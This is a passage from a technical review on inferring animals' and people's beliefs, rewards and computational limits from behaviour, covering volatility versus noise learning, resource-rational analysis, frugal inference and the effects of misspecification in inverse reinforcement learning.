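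Conditioning experiments suggest that animals distinguish volatility from noise. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone predicted a shock. A few surprising trials without a shock made them learn faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals that had been rewarded on only some trials were slower to learn that rewards had stopped. Both groups had experienced less predictable outcomes, and a model with volatility alone predicts faster learning in both. Piray and Daw's model attributes the sudden omissions mainly to volatility and the constant unpredictability mainly to noise. A change in training also speeds up later learning in healthy rats but slows it down in rats with amygdala damage. The model reproduces this difference if it assumes that the damaged rats can't detect volatility.

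The noise-blind learner also reproduces Browning and colleagues' result. Its learning rate is already high in stable periods, so it can't rise much in volatile ones. If this explanation is right, anxious people should learn faster in general. Browning and colleagues found no significant overall effect, but their sample was small. In the stable period, where Piray and Daw expected the clearest effect, the correlation between anxiety and learning rate was 0.26 (p = 0.16). In a later study of 122 people, anxious participants were more likely to switch options after a loss, as people with high learning rates would be.

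### Testing people on both

Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, varied volatility and noise (stochasticity) in the same experiment. In the first of two large samples, 223 people moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by an invisible bird. The bird moved randomly between trials, which produced the volatility, and the wind blew the bags off course, which produced the noise. Participants knew about the bird's movement and the wind, but not how strong each was.

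The position of the bucket shows a person's prediction directly. The researchers could therefore measure learning rates by comparing how far the person moved the bucket with how far the last bag had landed from it. They did not need a model of how beliefs become choices. For a learner who knows the true variances, the formula above gives these learning rates after many trials:

| | Low noise ($s = 16$) | High noise ($s = 64$) |
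|---|---|---|
| Low volatility ($v = 4$) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| High volatility ($v = 49$) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

On average, people adjusted their learning rates in the right direction, raising them when volatility was high and lowering them when noise was high. Their rates were generally higher than ideal, especially when volatility was low. But almost 30% of participants had higher learning rates when noise was high, and 35% had lower ones when volatility was high. The noise-blind and volatility-blind models predict these reversals, though some probably reflect errors in measuring each person's learning rate.

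Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the bird task with 2,532 people and found the same opposite effects. Using cutoffs from an earlier sample, they classified 349 people as noise-blind and 315 as volatility-blind. They also combined answers to psychiatric questionnaires into two scores. Noise-blind participants scored higher than volatility-blind ones on the score mainly for anxiety and depression (p = 0.023) and lower on the score mainly for gambling and other compulsive behavior (p = 0.006).

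Support for Piray and Daw's account of anxiety is mixed. Across the whole sample, people with more anxiety and depression had higher learning rates in general, as the account predicts, but their response to noise did not differ significantly from other people's (p = 0.43). The link with general learning rates was also weak, accounting for about 0.5% of the variation between people. A generally high learning rate could mean that anxious people overestimate volatility, underestimate noise, or both.

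Fang and Piray also tested 723 of these people on tasks in which each outcome was a success or a failure. People with more anxiety and depression again had higher learning rates overall, and the effect was stronger when they were trying to avoid losses. People with higher scores for gambling and compulsive behavior again responded less to volatility. Fang and Piray add that some larger studies have failed to replicate the original link between anxiety and volatility.

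The results also bear on psychosis, but only indirectly. One questionnaire asked about psychotic-like experiences, and the answers contributed a little to the gambling and compulsion score. People with such experiences might therefore respond less to volatility, but gambling dominated the score, and the participants came from the general population, not a clinic.

In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning found that people were less sensitive to noise than in the bird task. Seventy people chose between two shapes while tracking the size of the wins and losses attached to each. The volatility and noise of the wins and losses varied independently across six blocks of 60 trials. Learning rates rose with volatility, but noise had no consistent effect. When volatility was low, people had higher learning rates in the noisier blocks, as if they had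 mistaken noise for change.

Differences between the two tasks could explain this. In the bird task, the instructions gave a concrete cause for each kind of variation, and participants had to predict only one quantity. Pulcu and Browning's participants had to track wins and losses at the same time and showed their beliefs only through their choices.

Pulcu and Browning tried to reproduce the pattern with a Bayesian model that estimates both volatility and noise. The intact model lowered its learning rate when noise increased, unlike the participants. A version that could not represent noise raised its learning rate far too much. The closest match came from a model that represented both quantities more coarsely, at the extreme only as high or low. This model still used Bayes' rule, but its estimates were too imprecise to separate noise from volatility reliably. Pulcu and Browning fitted the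 coarseness to each participant's choices, so some of the resemblance comes from the fitting. Still, the model shows that people could misattribute noise because they represent uncertainty imprecisely, even without false beliefs about how volatile or noisy the world usually is.

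## Limited computation as a rival explanation of suboptimal behavior

Inverse rational control assumes that an animal can be wrong about the world but updates its beliefs and plans without error, however much calculation that takes. This assumption excludes explanations like Pulcu and Browning's, which attribute errors to coarse representations of uncertainty rather than false beliefs. A real animal might understand its task well but be unable or unwilling to do all the calculation.

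Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this idea into a general method for studying the mind. An agent is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited computation, memory or time. It chooses among heuristics, which here means any procedures its brain can carry out, and the best heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\Big\{E_\phi\big[u(\text{result}) \mid h\big] - E\big[\text{cost}(h)\big]\Big\}.$$

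The first term is the expected utility of the resulting decision in the real environment, described by the world parameters $\phi$. The second is the expected cost of the computation, which depends on how long the heuristic takes, what mental resources it ties up, and what else the agent could have done with them. In the same notation, an IRC agent follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

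apart from the softmax randomness. The two formulas differ in almost every part:

| | Inverse rational control | Resource-rational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | Calculated from the agent's own model, which may be wrong | Calculated from the real environment |
| Options | Any policy based on exact beliefs | Only procedures the brain can carry out |
| Cost of computation | None | Subtracted from the utility |
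| Source of suboptimal behavior | False assumptions or unusual rewards | Shortcuts that save more than they lose |

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics, so the agent does not have to work out the best one for itself. Doing so could take more effort than the heuristic saves. A second version of their formula covers agents with limited information about their environment, so an animal could have both a mistaken model and limited computation.

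### Errors without noise

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argued that approximate inference causes much of the variability that neuroscientists attribute to noise in the brain. In their example, two companies poll voters about a politician every week. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100, so the best estimate gives the first poll a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. If true approval stays at 60%, the standard deviation of the weekly estimate is about 1.5 percentage points with these weights, but 2.6 if the politician simply averages the two polls. The extra variability comes from giving too much weight to the sampling error in the small poll, since averaging adds no randomness of its own.

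The effect can be much larger. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that judged which way a striped patch was tilted from slightly noisy images. One used the best possible filter, and the other used a filter designed for stripes half as wide. After they scaled both detectors to give the same average response, the second's responses varied 54 times as much. In another simulation, adding neurons to a network averaged out the neurons' independent noise but could not correct a network that gave too much weight to the less reliable of two senses.

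Some approximation is unavoidable, because the time needed for exact inference usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. Mammals, for example, have about a thousand types of odor receptor, and an exact calculation of which odors are present would have to consider every possible combination of odors.

Later work supports the general claim. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reported a study that identified inference as the main source of variability in behavior, ahead of sensory noise and randomness in choosing actions. In a note on another study, the lab (2020) explained that variability can come from poor assumptions instead of noisy neurons.

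The temperature fitted in IRC may therefore include errors of calculation as well as random choice. The polling example also shows that a false belief is hard to distinguish from a shortcut. The politician may think that both companies ask the same number of people, or may know the numbers and not bother to weight the polls. Either way, the estimates are identical, and IRC would attribute them to the false belief because its family of models includes no shortcuts.

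Some errors may have both causes. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of several striped patches (*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, 2019). They proposed that people allow for noise in their vision but are unaware of the noise they add when they combine the patches. On this account, people calculate imprecisely and also have a mistaken model of their own precision.

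### Putting a price on beliefs

Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025), in *Frugal inference for control*, brought the cost of inference into the POMDP framework. Their agent knows exactly how the world works but pays for the information in its beliefs. It minimizes

$$E\sum_t\Big[s_t^\top C_s\,s_t + a_t^\top C_a\,a_t + C_n\,I(s_t;b_t)\Big].$$

The first penalty, $C_s$, is for being away from a target state, and the second, $C_a$, is for the effort of moving. The third, $C_n$, applies to each bit of mutual information $I(s_t;b_t)$, which measures how much the agent's belief reduces uncertainty about the hidden state. For example, if a belief reduces the variance of a normally distributed state from 4 to 1, it contains $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit.

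When $C_n$ is zero and the system is linear with Gaussian noise, this is the LQG problem from movement science, and the agent should use a Kalman filter. With a penalty on information, the agent has to choose how to update its beliefs and how to act at the same time. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found that the agent uses exact Bayesian inference until the penalty reaches a threshold, where its strategy changes abruptly. Above that threshold, the agent deliberately leaves some uncertainty unresolved, and several different strategies become equally good.

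A small example shows how this happens. An agent tries to stay at one point on a line. Its position at each step is its last position plus its last action plus a random push with a variance of 1. It sees its position with an error variance of 2, and moving is free. Each unit of squared distance from the target costs 1, and each bit of information costs 8.3. Let $o_t$ be the position it sees:

| Strategy | Average squared distance | Information | Correlation between successive actions |
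|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference: $a_t = -\tfrac12 o_t$ | 2 | 0.50 bits | 0 |
| Smooth: $a_t = \tfrac23 a_{t-1} - \tfrac13 o_t$ | 3 | 0.29 bits | 0.67 |
| Reversing: $a_t = -\tfrac23 a_{t-1} - \tfrac13 o_t$ | 3 | 0.29 bits | −0.67 |

Exact inference has a total loss of about 6.2 per step, while the smooth and reversing strategies both have a total loss of about 5.4, the lowest possible at this penalty per bit. Exact inference is best only when the penalty per bit is below about 2.8.

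Movement in one dimension allows two equally good strategies, which are mirror images of each other, while movement in two or more dimensions allows infinitely many, related by rotations. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues describe one type of strategy as skeptical and serene, because it gives little weight to new observations and corrects errors gradually. Another type is credulous and reactive, because it relies on new observations and keeps changing direction to correct errors.

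### What this means for inferring beliefs

Each of these strategies looks like exact Bayesian inference under a mistaken model. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues give a formula for the dynamics that such a model would assume. By this formula, the smooth agent in the example above appears to expect its distance from the target to double at each step unless it acts, and the reversing agent appears to expect its old position to have no effect on its new one. Both agents actually know that only their actions and the random pushes change their position. A researcher who took these models literally would conclude that two agents with the same knowledge, goals and costs had opposite false beliefs.

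The mistaken models explain how the agents update, but not everything they do. If the reversing agent thought its old position didn't matter, it would have no reason to move. IRC also assumes that actions are rational, so it would have to fit the behavior with another combination of beliefs and costs or leave some of it unexplained. A poor fit could therefore be a warning sign, if the researcher has a better fit to compare it with.

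A penalty on information can also distort estimates of how much an agent minds effort. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found that agents under such a penalty correct their position more strongly. If the agents still use exact inference, the extra movement keeps them closer to the target, so they have less to keep track of. If their inference is not exact, the movement compensates for their poorer estimates. An observer who assumed that inference carried no penalty could conclude that these agents hardly minded the effort.

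Changing the environment can reveal differences between equally good strategies. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues simulated a hovering drone with a family of strategies that had the same costs in the simplified linear model used to derive them. In a more realistic nonlinear simulation, the skeptical and serene strategies did worse than others. The strategies also differed in how sensitive they were to small changes in the drone's mass and arm length. Such differences could help researchers identify which strategy an animal uses, but not whether it uses that strategy to save computation or because it has a false belief.

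So far these results come only from theory and simulation. The agents know the task and all three penalties exactly, and their strategies come from linear approximations. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues did not estimate the penalty on information from an animal's behavior.

### Estimating how far someone thinks ahead

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates computational limits from behavior. Its method infers an agent's rewards together with its inference budget, the number of calculation steps the agent performs before acting.

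In a softmax policy, the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to work out. Suppose someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and heads for it when the route is easy to find. In another maze, the route is just as long but harder to find, and the person goes to the blue star. A limited search can explain the difference, but a softmax policy cannot, because neither star has changed in value.

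If $n$ is the budget and $\eta_i$ describes how budgets vary for agent or group $i$, the log-likelihood of the observed actions is

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \ln \sum_n P(n \mid \eta_i)\,\pi(a \mid s;\,R_\theta,\,n).$$

The inner sum averages over the budgets the agent might have used for each decision. Trying every budget separately would take too long, so Jacob and colleagues use algorithms that can stop after any step and still give an answer. One run with the largest budget therefore also gives the answers for all smaller budgets.

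They first simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes. Their method recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. But the simulated agents used exactly the kind of search that the method assumes, and the softmax model was a weak baseline, since random guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time.

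The advantage was much smaller with human chess players. The method predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating, and an existing method that varies another feature of the search predicted 43.77%. As one would expect, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time.

These patterns are consistent with people searching further when they can or need to, but don't rule out other explanations. Jacob and colleagues estimated a single way of valuing positions from about 6 million moves and held it fixed while inferring the budgets. A player who searched deeply but misjudged the resulting positions might therefore appear to have a small budget. The people who choose fast games may also differ from those who choose slow ones. A stronger test would have the same players play at several speeds.

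In a third test, people described colors to a partner, and the computational budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about what the partner would understand. The method predicted the intended color about as well as a softmax model, with accuracies of 84.0% against 83.9% when grouped by skill and 82.7% against 83.5% when grouped by difficulty. Predictive accuracy alone would give little reason to prefer either account.

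### Two explanations of sluggish updating

False beliefs and limited computation can predict exactly the same behavior. Suppose someone uses noisy outcomes to track a hidden quantity. The quantity drifts with variance $v = 4$ per trial, and the outcome noise has variance $s = 16$. As in the bird task, the best learning rate after many trials is 0.39, but this person's is only 0.22.

Perhaps the person thinks the world is more stable than it is. As in the earlier example, believing that $v = 1$ would produce this learning rate.

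Or the person may know that $v = 4$ but find it costly to revise an estimate. Suppose the only thing they remember from earlier trials is their latest estimate, and changing it has a mental cost of $k$ times the square of the change. With a constant learning rate $\alpha$, the average squared error after an update is

$$W = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 s}{\alpha(2-\alpha)},$$

and the average squared change is $\alpha^2(W + v + s)$. The resource-rational learning rate minimizes

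$$W + k\,\alpha^2(W+v+s).$$

The answer is again 0.39 when $k$ is zero, and it is 0.22 when $k$ is about 2.8. The two explanations then predict the same estimate after every outcome, so more trials under the same conditions cannot distinguish between them.

Changes in the conditions can. If the researcher quadruples the penalty for errors, the cost of updating becomes less important by comparison. If the person has to remember a list of numbers at the same time, updating may become more costly. The table assumes that this extra load doubles $k$:

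| | Believes the world is stable | Finds updating costly |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Errors cost four times as much | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Extra mental load | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Person learns the true volatility | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The prediction about stakes has some general support. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) treats choosing what to compute as a decision problem of its own, in which the reward is the utility of the outcome minus a penalty for the mental control needed to reach it. The paper cites experiments in which people learned to exert more control when good performance earned a reward. Likewise, if the penalty for distance triples, exact inference again becomes the best strategy for the frugal agent on the line.

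Such tests can still mislead, because higher stakes may make people pay more attention and so discover how volatile the world is, which would change their beliefs as well as their effort. Unchanged behavior would not prove that the person has a false belief either, because some limits can't be overcome by trying harder. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' article, Ma and Woodford distinguish a fixed limit on a resource from a penalty that rises with use, and point out that people would respond differently to a change in the environment under the two. With a fixed limit, time pressure might be more informative than higher stakes, since it can reduce computation even if extra reward can't increase it.

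The timing of updates offers another clue. Someone who thinks the world is fairly stable should move their estimate slightly after each outcome. But if every revision takes the same effort, however small the change, it is better to wait and make a larger one. In *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2016), people tracked the changing probability of an event. They revised their forecasts in occasional jumps, although the experiment did not penalize adjustments. But they made small jumps as well as large ones, which the simplest model of this kind does not predict. Khaw and colleagues proposed instead that people are inattentive about when and how to adjust.

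Researchers can also try to rule out a wrongly learned prior as the explanation by giving people the prior distribution explicitly. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, did this in an estimation task. If people still make errors, difficulty in calculating with the prior becomes a more likely cause.

### Can a resource cost explain anything?

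A researcher who can choose any cost of computation can make any behavior look resource-rational, for example by giving the observed strategy a cost of zero and every other strategy an enormous cost. This explains as little as assuming that the animal finds whatever it does rewarding.

Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths' article raised versions of this objection. Bates, Sims and Jacobs warned of "just-so" theorizing if researchers assume a shortage of time in one task, memory in another and attention in a third. They recommended assuming the same kind of limit in every task, namely a limit on how much information a system can carry. Davis and Marcus added that the claim becomes empty if whatever the brain does counts as the best its structure allows. They also cited deaths from taking dangerous selfies as a reason to doubt that people manage their mental effort well.

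Lieder and Griffiths replied that researchers must either base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. They rejected treating all limits as one kind, because having little time is different from having a small working memory. They also acknowledged that poor performance could come from a poor strategy, limited resources or both. To deal with this, they assumed that the strategy is the best available, which leaves only the resources to estimate.

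That assumption plays the same role as the assumption of rationality in IRC, and it has the same weakness. If the strategy is actually poor, the researcher will infer a limit that isn't there. Resource-rational models also have more quantities to estimate. According to Lieder and Griffiths, traditional rational models can vary the prior, the data and the utility function, and resource-rational models add the available computational resources and their costs. Leaving all of these free at once would worsen the ambiguity between beliefs and rewards.

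The reply is more convincing once a researcher has committed to a particular cost function. For the person tracking the drifting quantity, some value of $k$ can explain any learning rate between 0 and 0.39, but no positive value can explain a higher one. In the bird task, people's learning rates were generally higher than ideal, which counts against this kind of cost function as a general explanation. A researcher who has estimated $k$ at 2.8 from the original task must also keep that value when the penalty for errors quadruples, so the learning rate should rise from 0.22 to 0.30. If it stays at 0.22, this explanation of the person's low learning rate is wrong.

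## Errors that arise when the assumed family of models is wrong

Wu and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues recovered the parameters of simulated agents that all belonged to the family of models being fitted. A real animal may not belong to that family, a problem statisticians call misspecification. The algorithm will still return the parameters of whichever agent in the family comes closest to the animal, so recovering parameters from simulated agents cannot show that a method works on animals.

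Parameter recovery with the correct model is better treated as a baseline for judging the effect of a wrong one. *Lévy Versus Wiener* takes this approach with models of decision-making in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Even with the correct model, recovery ranged from almost perfect for the distance between thresholds ($R^2 = 0.99$) to almost nonexistent for variability in the starting point ($R^2 = 0.07$).

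Good parameter recovery and uncorrelated fitted parameters show that a task can separate a model's parameters if the subjects follow the model, but researchers sometimes conclude more than this. *Did you see the sound?* fits a Bayesian model of how people combine sights and sounds. Recovery was good, with $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.94, and the fitted parameters were uncorrelated when visibility was high. The study takes the lack of correlation as confirmation that the model separates people's beliefs about a common cause from their sensory noise.

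### How a habit turns into a belief

Suppose an animal chooses between a box on its left and a box on its right. Each holds food half the time, and the animal knows this. Its temperature is 0.1, but it also has a slight tendency to turn right, which adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the right-hand box. It therefore goes right 62% of the time. If $b_R$ and $b_L$ are its beliefs about the two boxes and food is worth 1, the log odds are

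$$\frac{b_R - b_L}{0.1} + 0.5 = \frac{(b_R + 0.05) - b_L}{0.1}.$$

A model without the motor bias fits these choices perfectly if it includes a belief that overestimates the right-hand box by 0.05. If the researcher assumes that the animal's beliefs are correct, the fitted model can instead give food on the right a 10% higher value.

After 1,000 choices, and with the temperature known, the 95% confidence interval for the overestimate runs from about 0.037 to 0.063. This excludes the true value of zero, and more data would only narrow the interval around 0.05. A parameter recovery test would not reveal the error, because the algorithm would correctly find an overestimate of 0.05 in simulated agents that had one.

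Habits can distort estimates of learning in the same way. Many studies have reported that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Suppose someone values two options at 0.5 each and has a learning rate of 0.5 for all outcomes. A success raises the value of the chosen option to 0.75, and a failure lowers it to 0.25. With a temperature of 0.25, the log odds of repeating the choice are 1 after a success and −1 after a failure. A habit of repeating choices might add 0.5 to both, giving 1.5 and −0.5. To match these log odds, a model without a habit must assign the chosen option a value of 0.875 after a success and 0.375 after a failure. These values imply learning rates of 0.75 for successes and 0.25 for failures, so the habit appears as a bias toward learning from good outcomes.

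Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, produced this error in simulations and then looked for it in people. They tested 143 people in each of two versions of a choice task. When they fitted a model without a habit, they found the usual bias toward good outcomes. When they added a habit that built up over several choices, the bias disappeared (p = 0.59 in the version that showed only the chosen option's outcome). A habit that depended only on the last choice left some of the bias (p = 0.03), so including a habit of the wrong form was not enough. The bias remained after the correction in only one of two published data sets.

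Fitting a model with the wrong learning rule can make a rational learner look biased. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) simulates a learner that uses Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior, to estimate how often an option gives a reward. After $t$ outcomes, the next one moves the estimate by $1/(t+3)$ of the prediction error, whether the outcome is good or bad, so the learning rate falls from a third for the first outcome to a tenth for the eighth. When Godara fitted a model with constant learning rates to this learner's choices, the fitted model gave more weight to outcomes that supported those choices. Falling learning rates make a learner switch options less often, and a constant-rate model can reproduce this only through a bias.

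This result shows that people's choices can look biased even when they have no bias, but it does not show that people are unbiased. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, a bias toward good outcomes in a gambling task remained after the researchers allowed for habit, but disappeared once they let learning rates change over time. However, the choices of 55 participants favored the simpler model and those of 54 favored the model with changing rates, so the data could not determine which was right.

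Leaving out one parameter can bias the estimates of several others. In a simulation in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a decision model without variability in its starting point underestimated three of its remaining parameters and overestimated two. The paper recommends including this variability when people make many fast errors, even though it is recovered poorly (a correlation below 0.57). A researcher who kept only the parameters that passed a recovery test would have left it out and distorted the other estimates.

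The record of what the agent saw can also be incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's good decision may look poor if the data omit something the doctor knew, and the inferred rewards may then be misleading. Their algorithm estimates how much information could be missing, and they tested it on simulated tasks and intensive care records.

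### When the response scale changes the apparent percept

For years, some studies of how people judge their direction of movement from optic flow have found that people report directions too close to straight ahead, while others have found the opposite. Sun, Xu and Stocker (2025), in *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation*, traced the conflicting results to the range of answers that the experiments allowed.

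In the main experiment, 18 people watched half-second displays that simulated movement up to 33 degrees to either side. They then reported the direction by moving a dot along an arc, whose length varied at random between trials (80, 160 or 240 degrees). Their answers were too close to straight ahead with the shortest arc and too far from it with the longest, even though the displays were the same in all three conditions.

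A researcher who had used only the shortest arc could easily have attributed to people a belief they don't hold. If people report 80% of the true angle on average, a Gaussian prior centered on straight ahead and twice as wide as the measurement error would produce exactly this result, as in the slow-speed example. The mistake would become obvious only in a second experiment with the longest arc, where people might report 120% of the true angle, which no such prior can explain, whatever its width.

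Sun and colleagues added a response rule to a Bayesian model of perception, in which the reported direction equals the perceived direction multiplied by a factor that depends on the arc. The prior and sensory noise stay the same. This model reproduced both the average answers and their variability well. The factor for the longest arc was about 1, so the model implies that people perceive directions as farther from straight ahead than they are, and that shorter arcs compress their answers.

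That conclusion depends on the prior, which the researchers took from separate measurements of how finely people distinguish directions. The model also misses a small wiggle in the errors within about 15 degrees of straight ahead. Sun and colleagues suggest that the prior may have extra peaks there, or that people may sort directions into categories. They gave participants no feedback and expect that feedback would remove much of the bias, so trained monkeys working for juice may be less prone to this error.

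### How far wrong the rewards can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which mistakes inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. They consider an observer with unlimited data who assumes one rule for turning rewards into actions, while the agent uses another. The observer finds rewards that explain the behavior under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate ask whether these rewards still rank policies as the true rewards do, or at least give the same best policies.

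If the observer assumes that the agent is strictly optimal, any error in the model can lead to the wrong rewards. A softmax model tolerates some errors. If only its temperature is wrong, the inferred rewards still rank every policy correctly. If the agent's randomness takes another form but the best action is still the most likely one in every state, the inferred rewards at least identify the best policies. But none of the standard models can guarantee correct identification of the best policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. This is a reason to estimate the dynamics that an animal assumes, as IRC does, instead of taking them to be correct.

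The 2022 result requires the inferred rewards to have exactly the same best policies as the true rewards. It does not show whether small errors in the assumed model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. To address this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

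In the earlier example of the den and food patch, suppose the animal's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. Potential-based shaping leaves choices unchanged only if it uses the right discount factor. The observer might infer rewards that include a potential of 100 at the patch, since these fit the choices as well as any others under the assumed factor. If we then use those rewards with the true factor, a penalty of $(0.90 - 0.89) \times 100 = 1$ remains for every step that ends at the patch, and we would predict that the animal never leaves the den.

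Restricting the rewards prevents this failure. If the observer assumes that staying is worth 0 in both places, and knows the temperature, the inferred reward is −0.14 for walking and 0.94 for eating, compared with true values of −0.20 and 1. The same error of 0.01 now makes the inferred penalty for walking about 29% too small. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

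Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first showed that, for any data set with continuous actions, they could construct a person whose behavior differs only slightly from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data but not those of almost identical actions.

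They then proved that such large errors cannot occur under certain conditions. Let $\theta$ be the true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed policy. If the true parameters are identifiable, and both policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters, then

$$E\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

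$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of each action curves downward as the parameters change, and $c$ is the minimum curvature. If a change in one parameter can be exactly offset by a change in another, as with the pessimist's beliefs and costs, the log-probability is flat in one direction, so $c$ would be zero and the formula would give no bound.

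The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that when a person has wrong beliefs about transitions, the difference between the policies is at most $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities. With two actions, rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4. With a difference of 4, the model could give a probability of only 2% to an action that the person always takes.

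Hong and colleagues' experimental results were more encouraging than this number. In grid mazes, simulated agents underestimated a 30% chance of slipping, and errors in the inferred reward grew gradually with the difference between assumed and actual behavior. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play toward this policy, the estimated reward improved steadily. But the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, and a researcher estimating an animal's costs and beliefs together can make more kinds of error.

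Skalse and Abate object that the true reward is rarely identifiable, and that the distance between parameters can mislead. Doubling all the rewards changes the parameters but not the ranking of policies, while tiny rewards and their negatives have similar parameters but lead to opposite behavior. IRC uses small families of agents, so the result of Hong and colleagues may be more relevant to it than the worst case over all rewards, provided that the researcher checks that the result's conditions hold.

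*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another limited guarantee. If some reward close to the true one explains the agent's behavior in every environment considered, the inferred reward transfers about as well as the agent's own behavior. The guarantee covers an agent that is slightly mistaken about its objective, but not one with an arbitrary bias.

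### Learning the biases from data

Researchers who do not know how an agent departs from rationality can try to learn this along with its rewards. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning and then used the network to infer rewards. They assumed that the agent plans the same way across many similar tasks.

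They simulated 12 agents in 14 × 14 grid mazes. Some were shortsighted, some were tempted by nearby rewards, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half chose with softmax randomness. For each method, the researchers calculated how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

| Treatment of the agent's planning | Average share of maximum reward |
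|---|---|
| Network trained on strictly optimal agents | 67.0% |
| Network trained on softmax agents | 79.7% |
| Network trained on the agent in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planning and rewards learned together, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Planning and rewards learned together, without this start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network was an imperfect planner. For the strictly optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases, but in their results this depended on the agent. The exact algorithm did better for all six agents that made no random choices, including the overconfident one, but it earned less than 10% for two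 of the noisy agents.

The method in the last row predicted actions best, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. For the strictly optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, while the exact algorithm predicted only 25.7%. The errors in the learned planner and the learned rewards compensated for each other, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

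A later study, *Human irrationality* (2021), found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed reward inference more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a shortsighted agent may go to a small reward because it does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Fitting a softmax model to this behavior gives nearly equal estimates for the two rewards.

More recent work often focuses on a particular bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate what an agent pays attention to as it plans. They applied the method to artificial agents in driving scenarios from real traffic, so it still needs to be tested on people. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people whose confirmation bias distorts what they learn from experience. No amount of observation alone can separate this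 bias from their preferences, but the paper proves that a series of interventions with zero reward can.

### Checks and what they can detect

Parameter recovery is still useful for finding programming errors and parameters that the data cannot determine. When recovery fails, repeating it without noise helps explain why. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, recovery of people's average values improved when the researchers removed the noise, so more data should improve it too. Recovery of the spread between values remained modest, which suggested that the model had more parameters than the task could support.

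A likelihood profile shows which parameters trade off. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best likelihood. A flat profile means that the other parameters can compensate. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, calculated when this happens to an observer's prior and loss function. They considered losses proportional to the error raised to a power $p$. When sensory noise is small and constant, an observer with prior $\pi_1$ and power $p_1$ behaves just like one with power $p_2$ and prior

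$$\pi_2(x) \propto \pi_1(x)\,J(x)^{(p_2-p_1)/4},$$

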